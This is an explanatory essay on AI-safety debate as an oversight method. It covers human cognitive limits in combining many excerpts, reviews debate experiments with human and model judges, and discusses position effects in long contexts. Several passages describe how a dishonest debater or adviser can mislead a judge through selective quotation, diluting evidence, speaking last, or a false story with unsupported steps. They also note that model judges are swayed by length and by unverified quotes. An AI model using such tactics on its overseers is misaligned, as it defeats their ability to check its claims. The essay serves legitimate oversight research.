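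The other remedy is chunking. A judge who thinks about the cost per bed of each ward has turned two variables, cost and beds, into one, and can compare more wards at once. But chunking makes some relational information inaccessible, according to Halford, Wilson and Phillips. If the cost per bed rises between two chapters of the hospital plan, the judge can't tell from that figure alone whether the costs went up or somebody removed beds. To find out, the judge has to unpack the chunk and consider both variables again.

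Experts can fit more into each chunk. Cowan cites research in which strong chess players had larger chunks than weaker players, but not more of them. He also draws on Ericsson and Kintsch's (1995) theory of long-term working memory, in which people who know a subject well have organised their knowledge so that one concept brings up many related facts. They can retrieve these facts quickly without having kept them all in mind. Cowan's example is a shopper without a written list who remembers needing three fruits, sees apples and bananas in the basket, and works out the third.

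An experienced site manager could read the passages about the water main, the foundations, the frame and the roof as a single chunk, an ordinary building schedule, and recall any part of it by thinking about what comes next. Someone who has never seen such a schedule has to build the chunk from scratch. Cowan expects a chunk made on the spot to contain no more than about four items, because the person has to hold them all in attention to link them. This puts the typical debate judge at a disadvantage, since the judge knows less than the debaters. Expertise may also help less with global flaws than with routine ones, because Halford thought overload especially likely when circumstances combine in unusual ways.

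### Three clauses, then six

A careful person should be able to relate the three moving clauses. They involve three variables, the weekends on which surgery, maternity and radiology move, and the judge doesn't have to consider all three at once. Suppose surgery moves on the first weekend. Maternity must then move on the second (page 31) and radiology on the first (page 148), but radiology can't join surgery on that weekend (page 262). Starting with surgery on the second weekend leads to the same conflict with the weekends swapped. So a judge who approves the plan after checking only pairs of clauses had enough capacity to find the conflict, but needed to try an actual schedule, which a critic could have suggested.

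Now suppose the pharmacy has to move too. The hospital has three moving weekends, and three more clauses bar the pharmacy from sharing a weekend with any of the other departments. That makes six clauses, one for each pair of departments, and a schedule can satisfy any five of them but not all six. Six separate clauses are more than most people can hold in working memory, and four departments is about where the academics began to struggle.

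The judge can chunk all six clauses into the single statement that no two of these departments may move on the same weekend. Four departments then need four weekends, and there are only three. The same statement would cover the 45 clauses for ten departments, so someone with the right chunk can follow a contradiction among far more clauses than working memory can hold.

But the critic's summary leaves out the individual clauses. Suppose page 262 allows radiology and surgery to move on the same weekend if an agency supplies extra technicians. The plan then works, although the summary still sounds right. To find the exception, the judge has to check the wording of each clause against a list of the six pairs. Each check is easy, but if the judge is 95% accurate on each one and the errors are independent, the judge gets all six right only about 74% of the time.

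The six clauses are also unusually easy to summarise because they all have the same form. Suppose instead that each clause gives the builders two options, such as finishing the lift early or moving surgery late, and that each choice affects what is possible under the other clauses. That gives up to 64 combinations, and there may be no single sentence that rules them all out. One workable combination would prove the critic wrong. A patient judge could go through them on paper, but few could do it in their heads. Leib describes in a dissertation how graphs and diagrams can help people handle relations they can't manage mentally.

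## How do people weigh many pieces of evidence, and when do more stop persuading?

The judge's main difficulty with the ten hints that the planners worked backwards from the budget is weighing them, rather than relating them to one another. People often combine evidence by rules very different from multiplying likelihood ratios, and under some of these rules a long list of weak excerpts does very little to persuade them.

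### Adding and averaging

In an experiment published in 1965, the American psychologist Norman Anderson gave people lists of adjectives that described a stranger and asked how much they would like that person. People gave a stranger with two very favourable and two mildly favourable adjectives a slightly lower rating than one with only two very favourable adjectives. This is what you would expect if people average what they learn, because the mildly favourable adjectives lower the average. If people added it up instead, every favourable adjective should raise the rating.

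He also found that four very favourable adjectives produced a higher rating than two. A simple average can't explain this, because the average of four equal numbers is the same as the average of two. Anderson's solution was to include the impression that people have before they learn anything. Birnbaum (1974) writes this initial impression as s₀ and its weight as w₀. If each adjective has a value s and a weight w, the averaging rule is

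impression = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + …)

With more adjectives, the initial impression has a smaller share of the total weight. The adding rule is the same expression without the division.

Suppose the judge of the hospital plan rates suspicion from 0 to 100 and starts at 10. The critic has one strong excerpt, a comment accidentally left in a cost table asking a colleague to get the figure under the grant, and one weak excerpt, the low price of concrete. A judge who adds might raise the rating by 40 points for the comment and 5 for the concrete. A judge who averages might value the comment at 80 and the concrete at 30, and give each the same weight as the initial 10.

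| Excerpts shown | Adding judge | Averaging judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| The concrete price | 15 | 20 |
| The comment | 50 | 45 |
| The comment and the concrete price | 55 | 40 |
| Ten excerpts as weak as the concrete price | 60 | 28 |

The concrete price raises the averaging judge's rating from 10 to 20 when it is the only excerpt, but lowers it from 45 to 40 when it follows the comment. Ten such excerpts on their own raise the rating only to 28, and a thousand would not raise it above 30. The ideal rule is a form of adding, although it adds the logarithms of likelihood ratios rather than points on a scale. Averaging is therefore a serious error when the flaw builds up across many excerpts.

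Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *“Top 10” reasons*, found signs of averaging in responses to real public campaigns. One campaign, from the US National Institutes of Health, listed ten reasons to quit smoking, which included both heart attacks and the smell of one's clothes. The researchers showed 34 smokers either the full list or only the two most serious reasons. On a seven-point scale, smokers who saw two reasons rated their inclination to quit at 5.4 on average, compared with 3.9 for those who saw ten. When 34 other people imagined designing the campaign, 88% preferred the list of ten. In a similar experiment with 107 students, three strong reasons to vote produced firmer intentions to vote than ten of mixed strength.

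These samples were small and the differences were only just statistically significant, so the true effect may be much smaller. But debaters could easily make the same mistake as the campaign designers. In a third experiment, about exercise, the short list worked better only for people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, so laziness alone doesn't seem to explain averaging.

Whether people add or average items depends partly on how they see them. In *Adding and Averaging Effects in Impression Formation*, people rated the economic status that sets of incomes suggested. Their ratings followed the sum when the incomes belonged to one person or family, and the average when they belonged to members of a group. A critic might therefore do better to present the ten hints as parts of a single case than as ten examples of how the planners work, although suspicions, unlike incomes, have no obvious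 total. The effect of additional bad news also varies. *Choices and affective reactions to negative life events* reports that more bad events were worse when they were about equally upsetting, but that in other situations an additional bad event made the whole seem better.

### Excerpts that prove nothing

An irrelevant excerpt can weaken a relevant one. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley named this the dilution effect in 1981. In one of their experiments, trainee social workers read descriptions of men and estimated how likely each was to be a child abuser. Their estimates were less extreme when the descriptions included irrelevant facts, such as a man's job, alongside relevant ones.

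James Shanteau had already shown the effect with beads in 1975. One box was 70% white beads and 30% red, and the other was the reverse. People watched an experimenter draw beads from one of the boxes, putting each back before drawing the next, and estimated the probability that it was the mostly white box. After two white beads, the correct probability was 84%, and their average estimate was 69%. The next two beads were one white and one red, which cancel out and leave the correct probability unchanged, but the average estimate fell to 64%. Another white and red pair lowered it to 61%. A defender could exploit this by answering the critic's strongest excerpt with a few harmless, irrelevant passages.

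Researchers disagree about why dilution happens. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes it partly to the conventions of conversation, because people usually assume that what they are told is relevant. A judge who expects debaters to pad their cases might not assume this. Peters and Rothbart found in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that irrelevant facts weaken a prediction when they fit badly with the type of person the relevant facts suggest, and can strengthen it when they fit well. A critic might then gain from quoting the hospital plan's spelling mistakes if judges think that careless spellers also budget carelessly.

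*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* questions whether people combine the evidence wrongly. Most experiments only compare one judgment with another, so they can't show which was mistaken. In this paper's experiment, participants judged likelihood ratios for simple perceptual stimuli, so the researchers could also examine each judgment separately.

Excerpts that are weak but relevant may do less harm. Nordmo and Selart (2015), in *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide*, gave 86 business students two strong claims and one weak claim about a fish-farming company's environmental record. For some students, the weak claim was a favourable one, that the company had bought greener lightbulbs. These students responded much like others who received three strong claims. Nordmo and Selart also cite experiments on carbon capture in which only completely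 irrelevant claims diluted strong ones, and only in arguments for the technology. With so few students, the 2015 study could have missed a modest effect, but its result makes it doubtful that adding a mild point always weakens a critic's case.

### Belief that moves too little

In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) asked people to use random samples to estimate probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives exactly. In the usual version of this task, people know the proportions of coloured poker chips in each bag, see some chips drawn from one bag, and estimate how likely each bag is to be the source. In the paper's three experiments, people usually changed their estimates less than the theorem requires, which psychologists call conservatism.

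Ward Edwards later gave a typical example. One bag has 70% red chips and the other has 30% red chips. Someone draws 12 chips at random from one of the bags and gets eight red and four blue. The probability that they came from the mostly red bag is 97%, but most people say it is between 70% and 80%. Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as they should after one.

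Suppose a judge gives each of the ten hints half the weight it deserves, measured by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. If the hints are independent and each has a ratio of 1.3, the judge reaches a probability of 0.29 instead of 0.60, and would need twenty hints to reach 0.60. Real judges might not fall so far short on weak hints, because Phillips and Edwards found less conservatism when each piece of data was less informative. But people were about equally conservative however much data they had seen.

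*Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes* ranks averaging and conservatism as the two best-supported findings about human judgment, and considers how they are related. A judge who averages would seem conservative, because each new item of the same value moves an average less than the one before. But that judge's shortfall would grow as evidence accumulated, while Phillips and Edwards found a constant shortfall. Some of the conservatism may also be reasonable. People who doubt that the experimenter described the bags correctly should change their minds less, and a judge has better grounds for doubt when an opponent of the plan chose the excerpts.

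People did better in a newer experiment by Sarnoff, where their final beliefs were close to the statistical benchmark on average. However, beliefs were systematically more extreme when people updated after each signal than when they received a single summary of the same information. A critic who shows ten hints one at a time, with the judge revising the estimate after each, might therefore persuade the judge more than one who only reports the number of hints.

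### The last word

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model in 1992 in which the effect of a piece of evidence depends on what the person already believes. In a simple version, belief runs from 0 to 1 and each excerpt has a strength s between 0 and 1. An excerpt that supports the flaw closes a fraction s of the gap between the current belief and 1. An excerpt against the flaw removes a fraction s of the current belief:

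supporting excerpt: new belief = old belief + s × (1 − old belief)

opposing excerpt: new belief = old belief − s × old belief

Suppose the judge starts at 0.5, and the critic and the defender each have one excerpt with a strength of 0.5. If the critic goes first, belief rises to 0.75, and the defender then halves it to 0.375. If the defender goes first, belief falls to 0.25, and the critic then raises it to 0.625. The judge clears the plan in the first case and condemns it in the second, even though the evidence is the same. Psychologists call this stronger influence of later evidence a recency effect. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) explains that the model predicts strong recency for mixed evidence and no effect of order if all the evidence points the same way.

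*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) confirmed the prediction for mixed evidence. Recency was stronger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, and it persisted after training meant to help people understand the task. Experience may not remove it either. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that evidence order influenced experienced tax professionals but client preference did not, while the reverse was true of inexperienced ones. Sarnoff found large order effects in only a quarter to a third of people, who overreacted to the latest signal when it conflicted with what they already believed.

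So whoever speaks last in a debate probably has an advantage with some judges, though this may not hold for very long lists. In the earlier studies that Hogarth and Einhorn reviewed, the first items tended to count most in series of 17 or more, possibly because people paid less attention as they went on.

### Surer but no more accurate

Stuart Oskamp (1965) gave 32 people, eight of them clinical psychologists, a young man's case history in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 questions about his behaviour and attitudes. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would get 20% right. Their accuracy was 26% after the first instalment and 28% after the last, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

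Paul Slovic and Bernard Corrigan found something similar in 1973 with eight experienced horse-race handicappers, who predict race results from past records. The handicappers chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 pieces of information they most wanted from a list of 88, and predicted the same races with each amount. On average they were no more accurate with 40 pieces than with 5, and three of the eight became less accurate, although the group's confidence rose considerably.

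The additional material in both experiments may have been of little use, in which case it couldn't have made anyone more accurate. But people still became more confident. So if a judge feels sure after reading forty excerpts, a debate's organisers shouldn't take that confidence as a sign that the last thirty-five helped or that the judge combined them well.

### Evidence as a story

Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed a story model, in which jurors construct an account of what happened, with causes and motives, and choose the verdict that fits it best. They doubted that jurors keep a running total of the evidence. When they interviewed mock jurors who had watched a film of a murder trial, nearly half of the events in the jurors' accounts were inferences that no witness had stated.

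In a 1988 experiment, they tested whether the arrangement of evidence affects verdicts. 130 students listened to a summary of a murder trial and decided whether the defendant was guilty. Each side's evidence came either in the order in which the events had happened, which made the story easy to follow, or witness by witness, as in a real trial. The percentages of students who chose a guilty verdict were:

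| | Defence evidence in story order | Defence evidence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution evidence in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution evidence in witness order | 31% | 63% |

A critic who has many excerpts can use this by connecting them in a single account instead of listing ten oddities in page order. For example, the critic could say that the grant letter arrived, the planners finished the cost chapter two days later, they cut the reserve and used an unrealistically low price for concrete, and the total then came to 99.7% of the grant. The judge has only that account to remember and can see what each excerpt contributes to it.

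But the students heard the same evidence in every version, so the difference between 31% and 78% came entirely from how it was arranged. Good order helps a false story as much as a true one. A false story can also include a step that no excerpt supports, such as an instruction to the planners to make the costs fit, and the judge may later remember that step as part of the evidence.

Most of the advantage of telling a story seems to disappear when the opponent tells one too. The students convicted at about the same rate when both sides used story order (59%) as when neither did (63%). In the hospital debate, the defender could reply with the story of the editor who revised the cost chapter in a hurry. This would be harder if the truth were ten unrelated accidents, because an honest defender would have no single story to tell. Pennington and Hastie thought that people have more confidence in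 a story if it covers more of the evidence, so the defender can also challenge the critic's story by citing excerpts it leaves out.

Stories may also work better at some points in an argument than at others. In a simulated civil trial, Shelley Spiecker and Debra Worthington (2003) found that the plaintiff's lawyers did better when they told a story in the opening statement and organized the closing argument by legal issue than when they told a story in both. A critic could tell the story first and then go through the points the judge has to decide.

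### When a longer list stops helping

People sometimes count arguments without weighing them. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo showed this in 1984 by giving students either three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for a compulsory final examination at their university. Some students believed the examination might start the next year, and others that it was ten years away. According to Catapano's summary in *15 reasons you should read this article!*, students with little at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. Students with a lot at stake were more persuaded by nine strong arguments than by three, but less persuaded by nine weak arguments than by three.

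Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people learn from experience that good cases tend to be long, and so use the rule that "length implies strength". The evidence for this is mixed. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that six arguments changed opinions more than two did, but only among people who expected to discuss the topic later. The others were influenced by how likeable the speaker was instead. In *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, students had a real stake because they could vote on their own examination questions, but nine moderately good arguments had no significant advantage over three.

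Catapano also describes an experiment closer to a debate, in which more arguments did persuade people more. Mock jurors read one, four or seven arguments from each side of a trial. They thought the defendant guiltier the more prosecution arguments they read, and less guilty the more defence arguments they read.

Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson found a much lower limit in 2014. According to Marketing Week's *For product claims, three is the magic number*, they showed 296 people advertisements for a cereal, a shampoo, a restaurant, an ice cream parlour and a politician, each with one to six claims. People liked the product most when the advertisement made three claims. A fourth made them suspicious of the advertiser's motives. CBIA's *In Marketing Three’s a Charm* (2014), an account of the research for businesses, adds that the limit doesn't apply if the audience thinks the source isn't trying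 to persuade anyone.

Later experiments only partly support this limit. *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) reproduced it only among people who weren't picturing the product. Nordmo and Selart tested two, three and four claims about the fish-farming company on 198 students. Four favourable claims made the students like the company more than two did, but the number of unfavourable claims made no significant difference. Students were far more sceptical of the unfavourable claims, perhaps because these came from a friend who worked for a competitor. The critic in a debate has a similar interest in making the plan look bad.

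Catapano and colleagues suggest that long lists have two effects that can cancel each other out. In one of their experiments, 374 people read either one or ten favourable reviews of a restaurant by the same person. Those who read ten thought the reviewer more expert but also more biased, and they were no keener to try the restaurant. In another, with 969 people, both effects appeared as soon as there were two reviews. Most participants (84%) expected a reviewer to post only one, and on average they thought 3.3 would be too many. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) also reports that more arguments make a source seem both more expert and more intent on persuading.

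### A judge who already expects persuasion

A limit of three claims probably doesn't carry over to debate. A fourth claim about a shampoo reminds readers that somebody is selling it, but a judge knows from the start that both debaters want to win. If the rules allow ten quotations, using all ten is normal, and a critic who stops at three might even seem short of evidence. Shampoo buyers also can't check whether their hair will be shinier, whereas a judge knows that the excerpts are genuine.

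Shu and Carlson measured how much people liked a product, and liking has no right answer. A judge who loses trust in a long list of quotations can be reacting sensibly to the fact that someone selected them. But this can also be a mistake, because hand-picked quotations may become informative only when there are a great many of them.

Paying judges for accuracy should help somewhat, since people in Phillips and Edwards's experiments learned more from the data when there was a payoff. Petty and Cacioppo's results suggest that people with something at stake look harder at the quality of arguments. But people who expect to justify their decisions may try to use everything they have read, including irrelevant details, which makes dilution worse.

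Tiredness could matter more than pay. Nordmo and Selart describe an experiment by Shu and Carlson in which some people had another task occupying their minds. These people didn't become suspicious at the fourth claim but were persuaded further by it. A judge who has spent an afternoon reading excerpts might likewise be more easily impressed by a long list than one who has just started.

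## How have judges done when they saw a long text only through quotes?

Debate researchers have mostly tested judges on short stories. Their usual source is QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, many of them old science fiction that judges are unlikely to know. Most studies used hard questions, which most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and everyone got right with unlimited time. The researchers kept only the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

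### Ninety seconds with the story

The experiment that Barnes commented on was one of these. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for one answer or the other. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotes of up to 250 characters each. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the arguments, the quotes and the story. They could click on a quote to go to its place in the story.

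The quotes helped judges a little, but the arguments didn't. Judges who had only the story were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Judges who also had the quotes were right 72% to 74% of the time, and those who had both quotes and arguments were right 68% to 72% of the time. Judges who said they had read the quotes were more accurate than those who hadn't, while reading the arguments made no clear difference. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a survey had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

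Lack of time may not explain this result. Judges who had quotes and arguments typically answered within a minute, and in pilot tests they did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Another possible explanation is that the two arguments didn't respond to each other, so nobody exposed the false one.

The same group therefore added a round of counter-arguments, each with its own quotes. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used 16 judges who had done well in a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw the quotes without the arguments were right 74.8% of the time, both before and after the second set of quotes. Those who also read the arguments were right 72.8% of the time before the counter-arguments and 72.2% after. When the researchers rewarded judges for abstaining unless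 they were at least 75% sure, the second set of quotes seemed to settle some doubts, as correct answers rose from 63.3% to 66.7% while wrong ones stayed at 13.7%. None of these differences was statistically reliable.

### Judges who never saw the story

Later researchers hid the story from the judge altogether, which is closer to the position of a judge who has no time to read a 300-page plan. They usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one of the two answers, the wrong one half the time. In most versions, the judge can ask the expert questions. Consultancy imitates a person supervising one AI system that may be misleading them.

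Michael and colleagues held debates with 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The judge could end a debate after any round and faced a small penalty for continuing. On average, judges saw only 3.5% of the story, about 970 characters or 170 words, and were right 84% of the time. With a single adviser, they saw 5.8% of the story but were right only 74% of the time.

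Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. The stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words in total, including quotes. Software marked the quotes that matched the story exactly. The judges were 21 people and several language models.

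Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, went further and trained a small model to win debates. Each side made two speeches about a story that could run to over 10,000 tokens. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on earlier verdicts by people. These are the results for all three studies:

| Debaters and judges | Debate | Single adviser | No help | Whole story |
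|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, human judges (2023) | 84% | 74% | about 50% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Model debaters, human judges (2024) | 88% | 78% | 60% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| Model debaters, model judges (2024) | 76% | 54% | 48% | 92.5% |
| Trained model debaters, trained model judge (2024) | 77% | 68% | not tested | not tested |

Debate beats the single adviser in every row, but the adviser is a weak baseline because the researchers make it argue for the wrong answer half the time. The judge with no help is also easy to beat. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that a judge in a debate like this has more information about the text as well as help interpreting it, so some of the improvement must come from reading relevant passages.

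In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro for the debaters and equal or weaker models as judges. In three of their nine tasks, including QuALITY, the judge couldn't see the source text. On these tasks, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, and all but the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than with neither debate nor text. But every judge did best when it read the whole text without debate.

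*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar result for a model judge that looked for errors in summaries. Selecting the evidence for the judge in advance slightly lowered its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faulty and sound summaries) from 0.692 to 0.680. So a few chosen quotes are probably a poor substitute for a text that is short enough for a model to read properly.

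Arnesen and colleagues also measured how much a judge gains from weighing both sides' evidence together. Each adviser argued for one answer. When the judge read their cases separately and the researchers averaged the two verdicts, accuracy was 72%. When it read both cases together, accuracy was 75%. Accuracy reached 77% in a real debate, where the debaters could also respond to each other. Seeing all the quotes at once therefore raised accuracy by about three points, and rebuttal added at most another two.

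### Do more quotes help?

In the study by Michael and colleagues, single advisers quoted more than debaters did, but their judges still did worse. The researchers suggest that judges have no reason to trust a lone adviser, who has to rely on quotes, whereas a debater's claim becomes more believable if the opponent can't refute it. A dishonest adviser can also quote at length from the parts of the story that fit the wrong answer, with no opponent there to quote the rest.

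Quotes seem more useful than the arguments around them, at least to a model. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately with only the debaters' quotes than with quotes and arguments together. It did worst with arguments alone, which made lying easier. People may also find quotes more useful, since 13 of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on them.

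Extra debate rounds didn't help in any of the three studies that tested them with model judges. More rounds give debaters space to quote more, which should help if a question requires many excerpts. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that accuracy was highest after one or two. With more rounds, the stronger judge, GPT-4-Turbo, stayed about as accurate, while GPT-3.5 became clearly worse. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Arnesen and colleagues found none between one and two.

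Later debate rounds may have contained little new evidence. In Michael and colleagues' debates, 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted was repetition, compared with 3% for human debaters. Repeated quotes leave the judge with fewer distinct excerpts to combine.

Arnesen and colleagues found that training partly fixed this problem. By the end of training, their debaters' speeches contained nearly twice as many quoted words as at the start, and the judge's accuracy had risen by four percentage points. Training also changed other aspects of the speeches, so the additional quotes may not have caused the improvement.

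### Missing evidence and bad judgment

A judge may give the wrong verdict because the decisive passage never came up, because the judge overlooked it, or because the judge saw everything relevant but combined it badly. Michael and colleagues read through the roughly 25 debates that human judges got wrong in their study, and Khan and colleagues did the same for roughly 60 in theirs. Both teams labelled the causes of each error, and a debate could have several.

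| Cause of the wrong verdict | Human debaters (2023) | Model debaters (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence badly | 46% | 67% |
| Honest debater didn't properly answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Answer was hard to show with quotes | no such label | 26% |
| Answer required large inferences | 4% | 14% |
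| Debate was hard to follow | 4% | 9% |
| Judge made an invalid leap of logic | no such label | 2% |

Missing evidence was the most common problem. The model debaters often overlooked a quote that would clearly have shown the right answer or refuted the opponent. The problem was worse with a single adviser. Judges failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser in 52% of the wrong verdicts in the first study and 74% in the second. Debate probably works better than a single adviser largely because an opponent can supply the missing passage.

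Bad reasoning by the judge looks rare, since the 2% for invalid logic is only about one debate. But neither list has a label for a judge who had all the necessary quotes and failed to put them together. The researchers might have labelled such a case as inattention, false intuition or a confusing debate. Judges also can't fail to combine evidence that debaters never present, so better debaters could reveal more of these failures. The answers that were hard to show with quotes or required large inferences are the most worrying for global flaws, because choosing better quotes may not help.

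A judge's reasoning errors are easier to see when no text is hidden from it, as in one of the tasks that Kenton and colleagues used. The judge gets a list of simple statements, such as that Fae is a cat, and decides which of two chains of reasoning from them is correct. The researchers examined 12 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got wrong, and found that it had made a logical error in 11 of them. Often the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the opponent's reasoning.

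This is a small sample of failures by a model from 2024, so it gives no error rate for current judges. But it shows that a debater can find the faulty step in an argument, point it out to the judge, and still lose. In the hospital plan, the defender might correctly object that work on the north side can begin before the water main is moved, and the judge might still accept the critic's conclusion about the scanners.

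People also differ in which evidence they rely on. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges decided debates about short mystery stories, with accuracy ranging from 72% on one story to 29% on another. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be right more often, though this depended on the story's difficulty. No type of reasoning protected them from arguments that exploited their biases. Because the stories were short, the length of the text can't explain the worst results.

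### People and models as judges

Khan and colleagues had people and models judge the same kind of debate. People were right 88% of the time, and models 76%. But the researchers had chosen the 21 people from 30 candidates for agreeing with one another and giving good explanations, and these judges then practised for weeks. The model judges were also much weaker than today's.

Those models had faults that matter for combining excerpts. They favoured longer arguments even when these were worse. They sometimes changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, and could be more than 98% confident both times. They sometimes believed quotes the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

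The human judges were, if anything, too cautious. When they were at least 75% sure in debates where the judge asked no questions, they were right 94% of the time. But in the study by Michael and colleagues, when judges were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

More recent comparisons use better models but don't hide a long text from the judge. Carro and colleagues held debates about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. A single adviser didn't help them. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance.

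The results suggest that a debate can make a fairly well-informed model judge less accurate. They don't show that people are now the better judges, because the two models were more accurate before the debate than the people were after it. The models also had much less room to improve.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges who could see the whole problem, either a programming task or a visual logic puzzle, along with a stronger model's answer. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections as if they were testimony.

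Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the distinction matters for any judge of many excerpts. A judge who writes that the critic has found three conflicting clauses, without trying to fit the departments into the two weekends, is trusting the critic rather than combining the excerpts. The verdict might still be correct if the critic is reliable. Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement.

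### How many excerpts did the questions need?

Many of the QuALITY questions probably don't need many excerpts. Michael and colleagues excluded questions that readers thought they could answer with one or two sentences of context, but their judges still reached 84% accuracy after seeing only about 970 characters from both sides combined, less than four maximum-length quotes. Khan and colleagues noticed that honest debaters often lost because they had missed one decisive quote, so one quote would often have been enough. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judges can answer many of the questions right after the first round.

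These experiments therefore mainly test whether debaters can find the right passage and whether judges recognise it. They are good evidence of how judges would handle a flaw like the wrong total on page 88 of the hospital plan, but much weaker evidence of how they would handle the moving clauses or the ten hints. No judge in these studies had to estimate how often something happens in a story, as a rate claim would require.

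The experiments also don't show how the amount a judge needs to see depends on the length of the text, because their stories are all of similar length. A judge of the hospital plan would need about ten pages of quotes if the share had to stay at 3.5%, but less than half a page if the same 970 characters were enough. Khan and colleagues call it an open question whether their results extend to subjects that require much more evidence, such as a scientific dispute in which the debaters quote published research.

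No published debate experiment seems to have used the number of excerpts a judge must combine as its main variable. Researchers have varied the number of rounds, the training of the debaters and, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the strength of the models on both sides. The nearest result is a side analysis in the first study by Parrish and colleagues. For each additional quote supporting an answer, judges were 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose it when they also read the arguments, and 2.8 points more likely when they didn't. This measures persuasion rather than accuracy. The argument writers also chose how many quotes to use, so answers with more quotes may simply have had more evidence in their favour.

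*Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) varies how much a model may read, though without a debate. The model answers questions by choosing paragraphs to read, normally up to six. Changing this limit made no significant difference to accuracy on two sets of questions. On a third set, where a question can require up to four paragraphs from a pool of twenty, accuracy rose with the limit. Some of that improvement may come from having more chances to find the right paragraphs rather than from combining them.

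To separate the two directly, researchers could plant contradictions in copies of the hospital plan that take two, three, six or ten clauses to prove, and show the judge every clause that matters. They would also need sound versions with equally suspicious clauses, so that a judge couldn't succeed by always reporting a flaw. If accuracy then fell as the number of clauses rose, the cause couldn't be a debater leaving out evidence.

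## Do language-model judges still miss evidence in the middle of a long input?

A language model judging a debate has the whole transcript in its context, the text it can use at once, so it doesn't have to remember excerpts from one turn to the next as a person does. But it may still fail to use an excerpt because of where the excerpt appears in the context. Researchers call this a position effect.

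Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, first clearly demonstrated that language models can miss evidence in the middle of a long input. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave each one to a model along with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of up to 100 tokens. One passage contained the answer. The others were the passages a search system ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. They then varied only the answer passage's position in the list.

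Accuracy was highest when the answer passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it had only the right passage, and 56.1% when it had no passages. With the right passage in the middle of 20 or 30, its accuracy could fall below its score with no passages. Versions of the same models that accept longer inputs did no better.

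Some models had trouble even copying from the middle. In a second test, Liu and colleagues gave models up to 300 pairs of random codes and asked for the partner of one code. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of the open models did worst when the pair was in the middle.

### Why the middle is the hardest place

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. In each layer, attention passes information between tokens, giving some tokens more weight than others. Causal masking restricts each token to information from itself and the tokens before it. The model produces its answer from the last position, so a passage affects the answer only if its information reaches that position.

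Suppose a context has four excerpts, each treated as one token, and attention weights them equally. After one layer, the last position holds an equal share of each excerpt. After two layers, the first excerpt has the largest share, because the second, third and fourth positions already contained some of it after the first layer.

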